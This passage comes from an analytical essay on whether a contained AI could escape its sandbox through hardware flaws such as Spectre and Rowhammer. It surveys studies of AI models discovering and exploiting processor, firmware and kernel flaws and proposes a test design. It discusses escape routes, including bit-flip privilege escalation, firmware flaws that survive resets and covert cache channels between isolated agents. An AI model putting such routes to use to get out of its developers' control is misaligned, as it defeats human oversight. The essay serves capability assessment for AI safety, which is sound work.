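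However, an AI needs only one way out, so the difficulty of escaping depends on how hard the easiest remaining flaw is to find. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a mid-2026 article from a company that sells chip-security tools, reports that the main US database of security flaws listed 2 entries in its hardware categories in 2015, 115 in 2020, 265 in 2022 and 566 in 2025. This growth suggests that humans have not nearly exhausted the flaws within their reach, since they should then be finding fewer. Some of the growth must come from better labelling and from more people looking, and most of the entries are probably much less serious than Spectre.

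Individual discoveries are better evidence. Tol and colleagues cite Downfall, a serious leak in Intel processors that became public in August 2023, five years after the fixes for Meltdown. Downfall combined two techniques from earlier attacks.

New processor designs can also have old flaws. According to *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for processors, stated in 2018 that no RISC-V chip announced by then was vulnerable to Spectre or Meltdown. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* reports that academic researchers have since demonstrated all the major Spectre variants on commercial RISC-V processors. On one of them, they read the Linux kernel's memory at 338 bytes a second.

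Human researchers are therefore still finding flaws at a steady rate, and they are unlikely to have just found the last one they can. The objection is right that some undiscovered attacks may need superhuman insight, but it gives no reason to think all of them do.

### Would an AI have found them first?

Someone in an online discussion asked how hard it would have been for AI systems to discover and use historical hardware flaws if humans hadn't discovered them. They expected the analysis to be difficult but thought a serious attempt might produce a clear answer. The question is useful because it replaces an argument about "superhuman insight" with something people could, in principle, measure.

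The first reply raised the problem of contamination. Models are trained on much of the internet, so a current model that explains Spectre may just be reproducing what was in its training data. One suggestion was to test models trained before a flaw became public, but the famous flaws date from 2014 and 2018, before any language model could do this kind of work. Another participant suggested using less famous flaws, since there are many of them and they range from minor to severe. This helps only if the flaw is missing from the training data, which may well include papers that few people have read.

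People in the discussion also disagreed about what kind of thinking it takes to discover an attack. One of them, who admitted to a naive view, thought the work would be fairly easy to automate. Developers could write detailed descriptions of existing hardware and its bugs, generate artificial systems with fairly obvious weaknesses, and train a model on those until it could handle harder ones. AI might then become far better than humans at finding attacks. A sceptic replied that discovering Rowhammer or Spectre took reasoning from first principles, and that nobody was likely to find them by searching processor data for patterns.

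The sceptic's argument is stronger for Spectre than for Rowhammer. A program that repeatedly reads a few memory locations, then checks the rest of memory for changes, could find Rowhammer without any theory. Spectre causes only a slight difference in timing, which such a program could not detect.

Once people know what to look for, however, automated search works well. In fuzzing, a program tries huge numbers of random variations and watches for unexpected results. Tol and colleagues describe a fuzzer that altered known Meltdown attacks and found a new one, Medusa. Fuzzing also produced the irregular access patterns used in the Blacksmith attack on Rowhammer defences.

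*TREVEX* (2026) describes a search program that needs no access to a processor's internal design. The program tested 20 designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin, and found a previously unknown attack on AMD processors that lets even a malicious website leak data from the operating system. The search relied on lessons from earlier attacks, so its success doesn't show that a program could have found Spectre before anyone had the main idea. *TREVEX* also notes that people have discovered most attacks of this kind manually.

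### What would a sound test look like?

A good example exists for software, in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). (Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models.) According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers withheld the fixes for old bugs and separately asked each model which bugs it remembered, including some they had made up. A similar test for processors could work like this:

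1. Choose flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. For a model with data up to early 2026, these could include the AMD flaw from the TREVEX project, TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse.
2. Ask the model what it knows about each flaw, and include invented flaws to catch bluffing.
3. Give it an unpatched machine, the public manuals and all the research published before the flaw, but no internet access.
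4. Include machines with no known flaw, because the original discoverers didn't know that there was anything to find.
5. Count a success only if the model recovers a secret that the testers planted, and the same method fails on a patched machine.
6. Run a conventional search program on the same machines for comparison.

Testing a model that has already read about Spectre would measure its ability to find variants. To find out whether an AI could have made the original discovery, researchers would need a capable model trained only on text from before 2017, or before about 2012 for Rowhammer. They might struggle to train a strong enough model on so much less text, and they would have to make sure no later document was included.

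Nobody appears to have published either version of the test for processor flaws. In May 2026, *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, a paper on finding side channels with AI agents, noted that researchers had not systematically studied this use of language models.

### Where AI discovery of processor flaws stands

Arteris reported in mid-2026 that two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, had disclosed no processor side channels like Spectre or Meltdown, even though Mythos had found thousands of software flaws. Arteris gives three explanations. Hardware security is a much younger field than software security. Public hardware designs are roughly 10,000 times scarcer than public software, so models have much less to learn from. And chip makers mostly use private designs, so one flaw rarely spreads through thousands of products the way a flaw in shared software does.

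The scarcity of public designs is the only convincing reason why hardware flaws would be harder for an AI to find. A flaw's limited spread affects how much damage it does but doesn't make it harder to find. The field's youth could even help an AI, because human researchers have had less time to find the easy flaws.

Arteris also said that the models had found nothing in the firmware that starts a computer. This is no longer true of AI in general, since Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw found with an internal model. Firmware is still software, though, and headlines can blur the difference between software and hardware flaws. In May, news outlets reported that researchers, with help from Mythos, had developed the first public exploit of its type on Apple's M5 chip. *Apple’s macOS Security Reportedly Cracked With Help From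 Claude Mythos* (Kamel, 2026) explains that the flaws were in the operating system, not the processor.

As of early December 2026, no language model is publicly known to have discovered a Spectre-class flaw. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* credits TONTOU to Trujillo and Yan and mentions no AI involvement. TechRadar likewise credits Branch Target Reuse to university researchers.

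Some discoveries may not have been announced. Mhassni (2026), in *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs*, writes that Intel is a partner in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gives selected companies early access to Mythos. A chip maker that found a serious flaw in its own processors would have good reason to keep it secret until it had a fix.

A simpler kind of AI has already found new processor leaks. Tol and colleagues built a reinforcement-learning agent that chose sequences of instructions, ran them on a real processor and was rewarded for signs of a leak. It had no confidential information about the design, and the team assumed that the processor had the latest microcode. On two Intel designs, the agent found new sequences that leaked data during speculative execution. Tol and colleagues call these results initial, and they had specified in advance what counted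 as a leak. Even so, the results add to the evidence that a search can find new leaks without reasoning from first principles.

Language models have done well at working out how an undocumented processor behaves, a task that usually comes before an attack. Lyu and colleagues wrote 26 questions about properties that matter for Spectre, such as how many return addresses the processor can remember. To answer them, their AI agents designed experiments, wrote and ran the test programs, and interpreted the measurements. All the agents used GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

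The team scored only the questions whose answers they could check independently. The agents were right in 81.3% of attempts on a commercial RISC-V chip and 83.0% on a simulated processor. The simulation result is better evidence because the team varied the processor's settings and hid them, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training.

The results also help to assess a claim in *Why was cybersecurity automated before AI R&D*, an essay about software security. It argues that finding flaws is mainly a matter of search, so a model with weaker judgement than a skilled human can compensate by examining far more code. If every attempt on the commercial chip had had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one correct answer in five attempts would have been:

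1 − (1 − 0.813)⁵ ≈ 0.9998

The agents should then have answered practically every question at least once, but they failed all five attempts on one of the 16 scored questions. The sample is small, but it suggests persistence doesn't help much with a problem the model consistently misunderstands. Persistence also takes more time with hardware. According to the essay, checking a bad idea in software wastes little time, whereas the GPUHammer team spent about 30 hours testing each section of memory.

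Lyu and colleagues also noticed that the agent analysing the data tended to accept one explanation without the control experiments needed to rule out others. They added a program that checked the evidence and required more tests when the evidence was inadequate. An AI trying to discover an effect that nobody had described would need the same checks, but would have no reference answers to correct it.

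AI agents can also find ways around Rowhammer defences. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues at Microsoft gave agents seven defences that were too weak by design. The agents found patterns of memory access that caused errors or slowed the memory down, however much information about the defences the team withheld. This weakens Arteris's argument about the scarcity of public designs, although the agents were exploiting a known effect and each defence had a weakness to find.

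Some of this work doesn't need AI. *AutoPRAC* (Qu and Saileshwar, 2026) looks for attacks on the newer DDR5 defences that count row openings. It uses model checkers, which are conventional programs that systematically explore the states a design can reach. A contained AI that can run code might use tools like these instead of relying on its own insight.

AI systems' chip designs are another sign of how well they understand processors. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that agents at Architect Labs, a company in Palo Alto, designed and verified a processor with a new instruction set. In simulation, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core of similar size. The agents' original 141-page proposal contained many estimates that were far from what was physically possible, and the company deleted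 it once the agents had produced a more detailed design. Nobody has manufactured the chip, so the project is weak evidence of whether AI can predict the physical faults of real hardware.

### When "capable" and "superhuman" are close together

In some fields, the gap between an AI with the skills of a good engineer and one that can discover what human experts have missed is now small, although people debating hardware escape usually assume it is wide. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet security relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed since the encryption was designed.

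The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected their own move to those standards to be several years away, but now plan it for the first half of 2027. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes "Yes, it's a big deal" from Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing.

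Anthropic had published weaker results in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Many hardware attacks are just as easy to check, since a stolen password either works or doesn't. Easy verification helps an AI that has to test many ideas.

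Outsiders can't tell how much the human researchers contributed to the December findings, because the methods are secret. But experts had studied widely used cryptography for years without publicly reporting these weaknesses. If an escape required a discovery that human experts had missed, that alone would no longer mean today's AI systems couldn't do it.

Cryptography is an imperfect guide to hardware, however. An AI can look for a mathematical weakness by reasoning and calculation alone, on any computer, but it has to measure real hardware to discover a new physical effect. A contained AI may have access only to the machine its developers are monitoring.

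## Is having read about an attack enough to carry it out?

If a machine is still vulnerable to a published attack, a contained AI doesn't have to discover anything, but it does have to make the attack work. The argument from published attacks assumes that an AI with the skills of a competent security engineer could make it work. In the most direct test so far, models from 2024 and 2025 nearly always failed when they relied on what they already knew, but usually succeeded once researchers gave them detailed guidance.

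### What the papers leave out

The explanation of an attack is much the same for every chip, but a working program depends on timings and other details that differ between chips. The attacker also has to work out why an attempt failed.

Published papers often explain an attack without giving these details. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga, Geimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 83 papers on processor side channels from leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 41 lacked the code or documentation needed to repeat the work, and another 20 provided only some of it. Many also omitted engineering details that seem scientifically minor but are crucial in practice. As a result, researchers often have to rebuild an older attack themselves before they can compare a new one with it.

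Even complete code may fail on a different machine, because a new generation of processors can include undocumented changes that stop an attack from working. Seventeen of the papers report tests on only one platform, and 30 report no measurements of how well the attacks worked alongside other activity on the machine.

The survey left out papers only about speculative attacks such as Spectre, and Fayolle and colleagues warn that testing practices may differ for those attacks. But Spectre attacks use existing side channels to recover the data they leak, so anyone trying to reproduce one is likely to run into some of the same problems.

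### Three models and two published attacks

*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write working programs for two well-known attacks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and the open model Qwen3-Coder (July 2025).

One attack was the first version of Spectre, which makes a processor run ahead past a safety check. The other was Prime+Probe, which researchers demonstrated in 2006. Attackers using Prime+Probe fill part of the cache with their own data, wait while another program runs, and then measure how long the data takes to read back. A slow read suggests that the other program used that part of the cache and pushed the attackers' data out. Both attacks were public years before any of the three models existed.

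The researchers gave each model a description of each attack and of a small program to use it on. One AI agent wrote the attack. A second agent, running on the same model, tried it out, judged whether it had worked and suggested corrections. The agents had tools for measuring the processor's behaviour and could revise the attack several times within a run. Each model had ten runs at each attack on an AMD Ryzen 9 processor.

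GPT-4o produced a working Spectre program in two of its ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder never did, and no model managed Prime+Probe.

Some failures were close to success. Qwen3-Coder wrote each necessary part of the Spectre attack correctly in more than half its runs, but it never got every part right in the same run. In one attempt, GPT-4o put some of the right steps in the wrong place, so the processor finished its safety check before it could make a wrong guess, and nothing leaked.

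A simple calculation shows why an attack made of many parts is so unforgiving. Suppose it needs 12 parts, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 12 right in one run is:

0.8¹² ≈ 0.07

If the model gets each part right 97% of the time, the chance is:

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

The number of parts is only an example, and real mistakes are probably not independent. But getting moderately better at each part can turn an attack that rarely works into one that usually does.

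### Adding the missing know-how

Dipta and colleagues next looked for the gaps in each model's knowledge. They removed one part at a time from a working attack and asked the model to restore it. If the model kept failing, another agent studied the working code and the failed attempts, then wrote a short guide explaining why the part mattered, how to write it and where it belonged. Explaining why the part mattered was essential, because the models often ignored instructions that seemed optional.

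If a document still didn't help enough, a human expert revised it. The amount of help varied a lot between models:

| Model | Documents for Spectre | Revised by an expert | Documents for Prime+Probe | Revised by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The agents then wrote complete attacks from scratch, looking up the guidance for one part at a time. These are the results on the AMD processor, with the average cost and duration of a guided run:

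| Attack and model | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | $3.01 | 5.9 |
| Spectre, GPT-4o | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | $2.30 | 4.7 |
| Spectre, Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $1.25 | 5.8 |
| Prime+Probe, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $1.57 | 3.7 |
| Prime+Probe, GPT-4o | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $1.15 | 4.2 |
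| Prime+Probe, Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | $1.22 | 7.1 |

Counting failed runs, a working program cost about $1.50 to $4, not including preparation of the guidance or the experts' time.

The method also worked on an Intel laptop chip and an ARM server chip, where the guided models succeeded in 60–100% of runs with Spectre and 70–80% with Prime+Probe. The three chips differ in their cache layouts, some of their instructions and how long a fast or slow read takes, so a program written for one is unreliable on another until someone adapts it. The agents adapted the programs themselves, using measurements from their tools. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in reasoning or programming rather than from bad measurements.

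### Knowledge and feedback

Dipta and colleagues compared four designs to separate the effects of guidance, measurement and the second agent. All four used Qwen3-Coder to attempt Spectre on the ARM chip and could compile and run programs.

| Agents | Tools for measuring the processor | Guidance | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No | 0 of 10 |
| One | Yes | Yes | 5 of 10 |
| Two | No | Yes | 1 of 10 |
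| Two | Yes | Yes | 7 of 10 |

Guidance raised the single agent's successes from zero to five. Measuring tools mattered at least as much, since two agents with guidance succeeded once without them and seven times with them. Without measurements, the agents relied on assumptions from their training data that were wrong for this chip. They also couldn't tell whether an attack had failed because of a programming mistake or because it was poorly tuned to the hardware.

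The comparison lacks a fifth design, with two agents and measuring tools but no guidance. The unguided runs on the AMD chip used this design, and Qwen3-Coder failed all ten. So for this model, neither written knowledge nor experiment alone was enough for reliable success.

The benefit of a second agent is less certain. If one agent and two agents were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between five successes and seven would appear by chance about two times in three.

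There is still good reason to expect a second agent to help, because the single agent judged its own work badly. When nothing leaked, it often blamed mitigations or background noise, and it sometimes gave up on an attack that it had written incorrectly. The model in the Trail of Bits test may have made the same mistake when it dismissed hardware attacks as too unreliable on a computer with its mitigations switched off, though it may also have been right.

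The experiments in which AI agents worked out how undocumented processors behave had many more runs, so they give better evidence on dividing work among agents. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a single agent answered correctly in about 18% of attempts. Five agents with separate roles reached 69% on a commercial chip and 72% on a simulated one, but used about four times as much text. Adding the program that checked their evidence raised these rates to 81% and 83%.

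In one case, the agents had to find out whether a simulated processor fetched data before a program requested it, a feature that was switched off. Reading data in order was faster than reading it in shuffled order, which can be a sign of early fetching but here had another cause. Without the check, the agents repeated this test three times with small changes and then gave the wrong answer. With the check, the checking program detected that they had not made a second measurement they had planned and sent them back to make it, after which they answered correctly.

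An AI trying to adapt an attack may be able to catch such mistakes by running several copies of itself in different roles, if its developers allow that. Many agent systems already work this way.

### How far the results reach

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that really succeeds 30% of the time would fail ten times in a row with probability:

(1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

A score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%, although a 0 would be unlikely at the top of that range. A score of 9 out of 10 is compatible with anything from about 56% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o's improvement on Spectre, from two successes to six, could therefore plausibly be luck. Across the three models, however, guidance raised the total from 2 successes in 30 runs to 22 for Spectre, and from 0 to 22 for Prime+Probe, which is too large an improvement to plausibly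 be luck.

A low success rate is also less reassuring if the AI can keep trying. At GPT-4o's unguided rate of 20%, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Trying repeatedly helps only if the model sometimes gets everything right. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to write one essential part of the Spectre attack in all ten of its unguided runs, and more attempts might have failed in the same way. Repeated attempts would also give the developers more chances to notice them.

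The guidance was much more specific than anything in an ordinary research paper. It was written by an agent that could consult working attack code, and it addressed mistakes the model had already made. The guided results therefore show what a model can do with something like a good tutor, while the unguided results are closer to what it can do after reading the literature. A contained AI would have no tutor, and it would have no working example to compare with its own program unless it remembered one from training.

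The target was also easy. The agents knew what a successful leak should look like, and they attacked a small program that the researchers had supplied because it was vulnerable. A Spectre run counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the secret, but half of an encryption key is usually useless. A Prime+Probe run counted as a success if it produced a small, measurable difference in timing, even though it stole nothing. An AI attacking its own containment would first have to find vulnerable code and a secret worth stealing.

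Dipta and colleagues also tested the method on other vulnerable programs. They chose five published examples that the original attack could not exploit without changes. The guided models succeeded in 40–80% of runs, with five runs for each example. This shows some ability to adapt, but the examples were short pieces of code with a known weakness.

Both attacks only leak data, so neither can let an AI out by itself. The experiment did not include Rowhammer, which can also give an attacker new permissions. The researchers think attackers would probably need to do a lot more work to turn programs like these into real exploits.

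A test like this can also underestimate what a model knows, because some models refuse to write working attack code and offer only an outline. The researchers did not try to get around these refusals. A developer deciding whether a model could escape should not count a refusal as evidence that it lacks the skill.

### Would newer models need the guidance?

All three models are well behind those of December 2026, and no published test appears to repeat the experiment with current models. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, also from May 2026, describes agents that search for side channels in operating systems, which is a different task from making a known processor attack work.

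Progress on software exploits suggests that the old scores are a poor guide to newer models. On one set of known browser flaws, working exploits rose from 2 in 250 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 to 181 with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Both models are newer than any that Dipta and colleagues tested. Writing a processor attack is a different skill, but it also requires getting many steps right in one program, so success rates for these attacks could rise just as suddenly.

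Newer models also seem to depend less on having read about a particular flaw. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's test with old software bugs, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs from the source code alone. It found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised when the researchers asked about them, and ten of the other twelve. Prior knowledge may therefore have helped, although the unfamiliar bugs may also have been harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released only a few months after the Claude model in the processor experiment, found one of the 21.

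The most relevant recent result for hardware is still from Lyu and colleagues, whose agents ran on a 2026 model and designed their own measurements. On a second commercial chip, the agents reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions and left the other three undecided for lack of evidence. They didn't build any attacks, and all the chips were RISC-V, which is uncommon in AI data centres. But without tools for measuring the processor, Qwen3-Coder had succeeded in only one of ten runs, even with guidance. Agents that can design the measurements themselves need less help from human experts.

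The written guidance is also becoming easier to get. Dipta and colleagues have published their documents along with their code, so later models may learn from them in training. The benefit may be limited, because documents written for one model worked much less well with another.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents in separate virtual machines could exchange data through the hardware they shared, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. In most cases, the company had first pointed them to the channel or given them a method. Human researchers had demonstrated a similar channel between rented virtual machines in 2017, so the result is evidence that recent models can carry out a published hardware technique when asked. It is weaker evidence that they could steal a secret, because the two agents were cooperating, and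 the target of a Spectre attack does not cooperate with the attacker.

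## What do AI results on software flaws show about hardware?

The AI models of 2026 have a long public record of attacking software but a very short one of attacking hardware. Some of the same skills apply to both, so the software record is useful evidence about how these models might attack a chip, though it is much better evidence about what an AI could do after a chip error than about whether it could cause the error.

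### Turning known flaws into exploits

Many software flaws only crash a program. To write an exploit, an attacker has to find a way to use the flaw for something else, such as running code without permission. This has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which selected companies received in April 2026, was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using flaws that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Help Net Security calculates a success rate of 72.4% for Mythos Preview, but points out that every attempt started from a known crash and that the researchers had removed the sandbox around the engine.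 On an ordinary computer, that sandbox would still have confined the attacker.

ExploitGym is a broader test, with 898 tasks based on real flaws that developers have since fixed. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave each model a program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The model had two hours to run code that the program's security should have prevented, and had to prove it by retrieving a secret value. These are the results from May 2026 for five of the models, with standard defences switched off:

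| Model | All tasks (898) | Ordinary programs (520) | Chrome's JavaScript engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved about 17% of the tasks overall but only 6% of the Linux kernel tasks, which matter most for escaping a sandbox. Success rates fell substantially with the defences switched on, though some exploits still worked.

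Wang and colleagues counted an exploit only if it used the flaw named in the task. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks if any route counts. The larger number is more relevant to containment, because an AI trying to get out can use any flaw it finds.

Newer models have improved on this, though not always by much. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. In October 2026, however, Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reported that an unreleased Anthropic model had combined four flaws in Chrome so that opening a web page on an ordinary Mac started a program outside the browser's sandbox. The browser sandbox, which the Firefox test had left out, was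 therefore no longer a reliable barrier.

Models can also write exploits without source code. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 Windows kernel flaws that dated from after their training data ended. For each flaw, the models received the compiled software from before and after the fix, along with Microsoft's short public notice. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws and turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed it with 15 but completed no exploits.

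Microsoft had rated 14 of these flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to an attack. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of the 14 and wrote a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human attackers can do. Experts who consider a hardware attack too laborious to be practical may also be assuming a human attacker.

One result concerns reliability, a persistent problem in hardware attacks. ExploitBench is a test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process with 21 of them. For one flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but the model wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, had privately discussed the same approach with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee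 says that no information about this technique was public.

An AI with that skill might also make some hardware attacks more reliable. However, the uncertainty in the browser came from how the program arranged its memory. An attacker can influence that arrangement, but cannot change where the weak cells are in a chip.

### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. A model can't have memorised a description of such a flaw, so finding one is better evidence of reasoning than exploiting a famous one. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on zero-days because Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when given well-known Linux flaws.

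The oldest flaw they describe had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over a network. The crash required one number to be both below a certain value and above a higher one. This can happen because the computer stores these numbers in a limited space, and they wrap around when they outgrow it, like a car's odometer. If the numbers are far enough apart, both comparisons can be true.

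This is a small example of an attack that crosses layers. The program's logic was sound for ordinary arithmetic, but the computer's arithmetic follows different rules. The model found the mismatch by reading the code and needed no superhuman knowledge of the machine. An expert could have found the flaw at any time since 1998, but apparently nobody checked a case that seemed impossible.

The search that found the old flaw in OpenBSD consisted of about a thousand attempts, which together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful attempt cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which one it would be.

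Other flaws were nearly as old. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave complete control of a file server to anyone who could reach it over the network. No human helped after the first request. Years of fuzzing, as well as human review, had missed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The 18-year-old firmware flaw that Anthropic found with an internal model was in EDK II, code that many computers run at startup.

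Some outside evidence suggests that these are not just a few well-chosen successes. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, although the organisations were probably also searching harder.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* reports that his project received reports of five supposedly confirmed flaws from the model and accepted only one, of low severity. But other AI tools had already helped curl's developers remove two or three hundred bugs, so there may have been few left to find. Stenberg also says that all modern models are good at finding flaws.

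If simpler models can find the same flaws as Mythos, the ability is more widespread than the publicity about Mythos suggests, but the evidence that they can is mixed. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on a programmer's blog called I've done some things, collected nine flaws that Mythos had found. Several other models could identify each one when the programmer pointed them directly at it and told them what to look for. That help removes most of the search, so the result is evidence only that weaker models can recognise a flaw. It does suggest that a much weaker model may be able to understand and use a discovery once a strong model or a human has published it.

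### Memory and reasoning

Anthropic's December 2026 test with old software bugs helps to separate memory from reasoning. It used logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, often an unwritten one. The program usually gives a wrong result instead of crashing, so automated tools tend to miss the bug.

The researchers chose 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026, according to Help Net Security. Nine were in the database program SQLite, eight in an image library and four in two data-compression programs. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs, and it succeeded if any input made the faulty and fixed versions of the software behave differently. The researchers scored the inputs only after a run ended, so the model couldn't use the scores to guide its search.

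The researchers first compared four methods, all using Claude Mythos 5. In half the trials they gave the model only the code, and in the other half they also told it which rule the program broke.

| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and testing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
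| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |

A symbolic execution tool works out which inputs lead to each part of a program. It contributed little to the result in the last row, because the model found the 13 bugs by reading the code and the tool confirmed only two of them.

The researchers then gave nine models only the code, and Claude Mythos 5.2 did best. In the separate memory test, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs public by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 that came later. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to remember three real bugs, but claimed to remember invented ones about as often.

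Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Mythos 5.2 found five, Claude Opus 4.5 found one and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none. The older models didn't recall any of the other 12 bugs either, so the progress on these nine is the clearest sign that newer models reason better about code.

The study can't show how much memory helped. Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the bugs that at least one model recognised and 56% of the nine that none did. If recognition made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in three with so few bugs. A model might also have seen the corrected code in training without being able to recall the bug, which would make the nine unfamiliar bugs easier than they seem.

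The previously unreported bugs are stronger evidence. With the same method, the researchers found a flaw in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a security component that chip makers build into processors. Caliptra is meant to ensure that a computer runs only approved firmware, but the flaw could have let unchecked firmware run. An AI that exploited such a flaw might survive its developers' attempts to reset the machine. This is about as close to the hardware as the software results get, though the flaw was in code.

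The most useful result for judging hardware is probably that telling the model the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs it found by reading the code. With informal proofs as well, it found every bug. The researchers say that forming a hypothesis from source code alone remains a challenge.

Looking for a Spectre variant is easier than looking for a new physical effect, because the literature already states the rule to attack, which is that a processor's wrong guesses should not reveal secrets. Someone looking for a new effect doesn't know which assumption will fail. The study therefore gives some reason to expect that AI systems will find variants well before they find new effects.

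### From one wrong bit to control of a machine

Mythos Preview has done something very similar to the second half of a Rowhammer attack. Carlini and colleagues gave it a Linux flaw that a fuzzer had found in 2024 and developers had since fixed. The flaw let a program change individual bits just beyond a block of the kernel's memory.

The model wrote an exploit that arranged memory so that one of its own page tables was likely to be next to such a block. The exploit then changed a single bit in the table to give itself permission to write to a certain part of memory. It used that permission to alter a program that runs with administrator rights, which gave it control of the machine. The work took half a day and cost less than $1,000.

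Seaborn and Dullien's 2015 Rowhammer attack on Linux was similar, except that the flipped bit changed the location recorded in the page table rather than a permission. The model may have learned the general idea from such work, since page tables have been a well-known target for years. It still had to adapt the idea to an unusual flaw, which it did without human help.

The comparison with the Linux flaw fails for the first half of a Rowhammer attack. The Linux flaw changes a predictable bit every time, and the attacker can change it back. The exploit used the flaw to test whether a page table was in the right place, with little risk of a crash. A Rowhammer attacker can change only the chip's weak cells, and may corrupt other data while looking for a useful one.

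Another of the model's exploits resembles part of a Spectre attack. It began with a flaw that let a program read one byte of kernel memory it should not have had access to. The model used this flaw to read much of the kernel's memory, one byte at a time, and find where Linux had placed its data. It then combined the leak with a second flaw to gain administrator rights, at a cost of under $2,000.

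An attacker with a slow Spectre leak also has to choose which few bytes to read, so this skill should carry over. But the software flaw returned the correct byte, while about 8% of the data the TONTOU attack read was wrong. An AI that used Spectre would also need a second flaw, or a stolen password, to gain new privileges.

### Getting past Apple's memory protection

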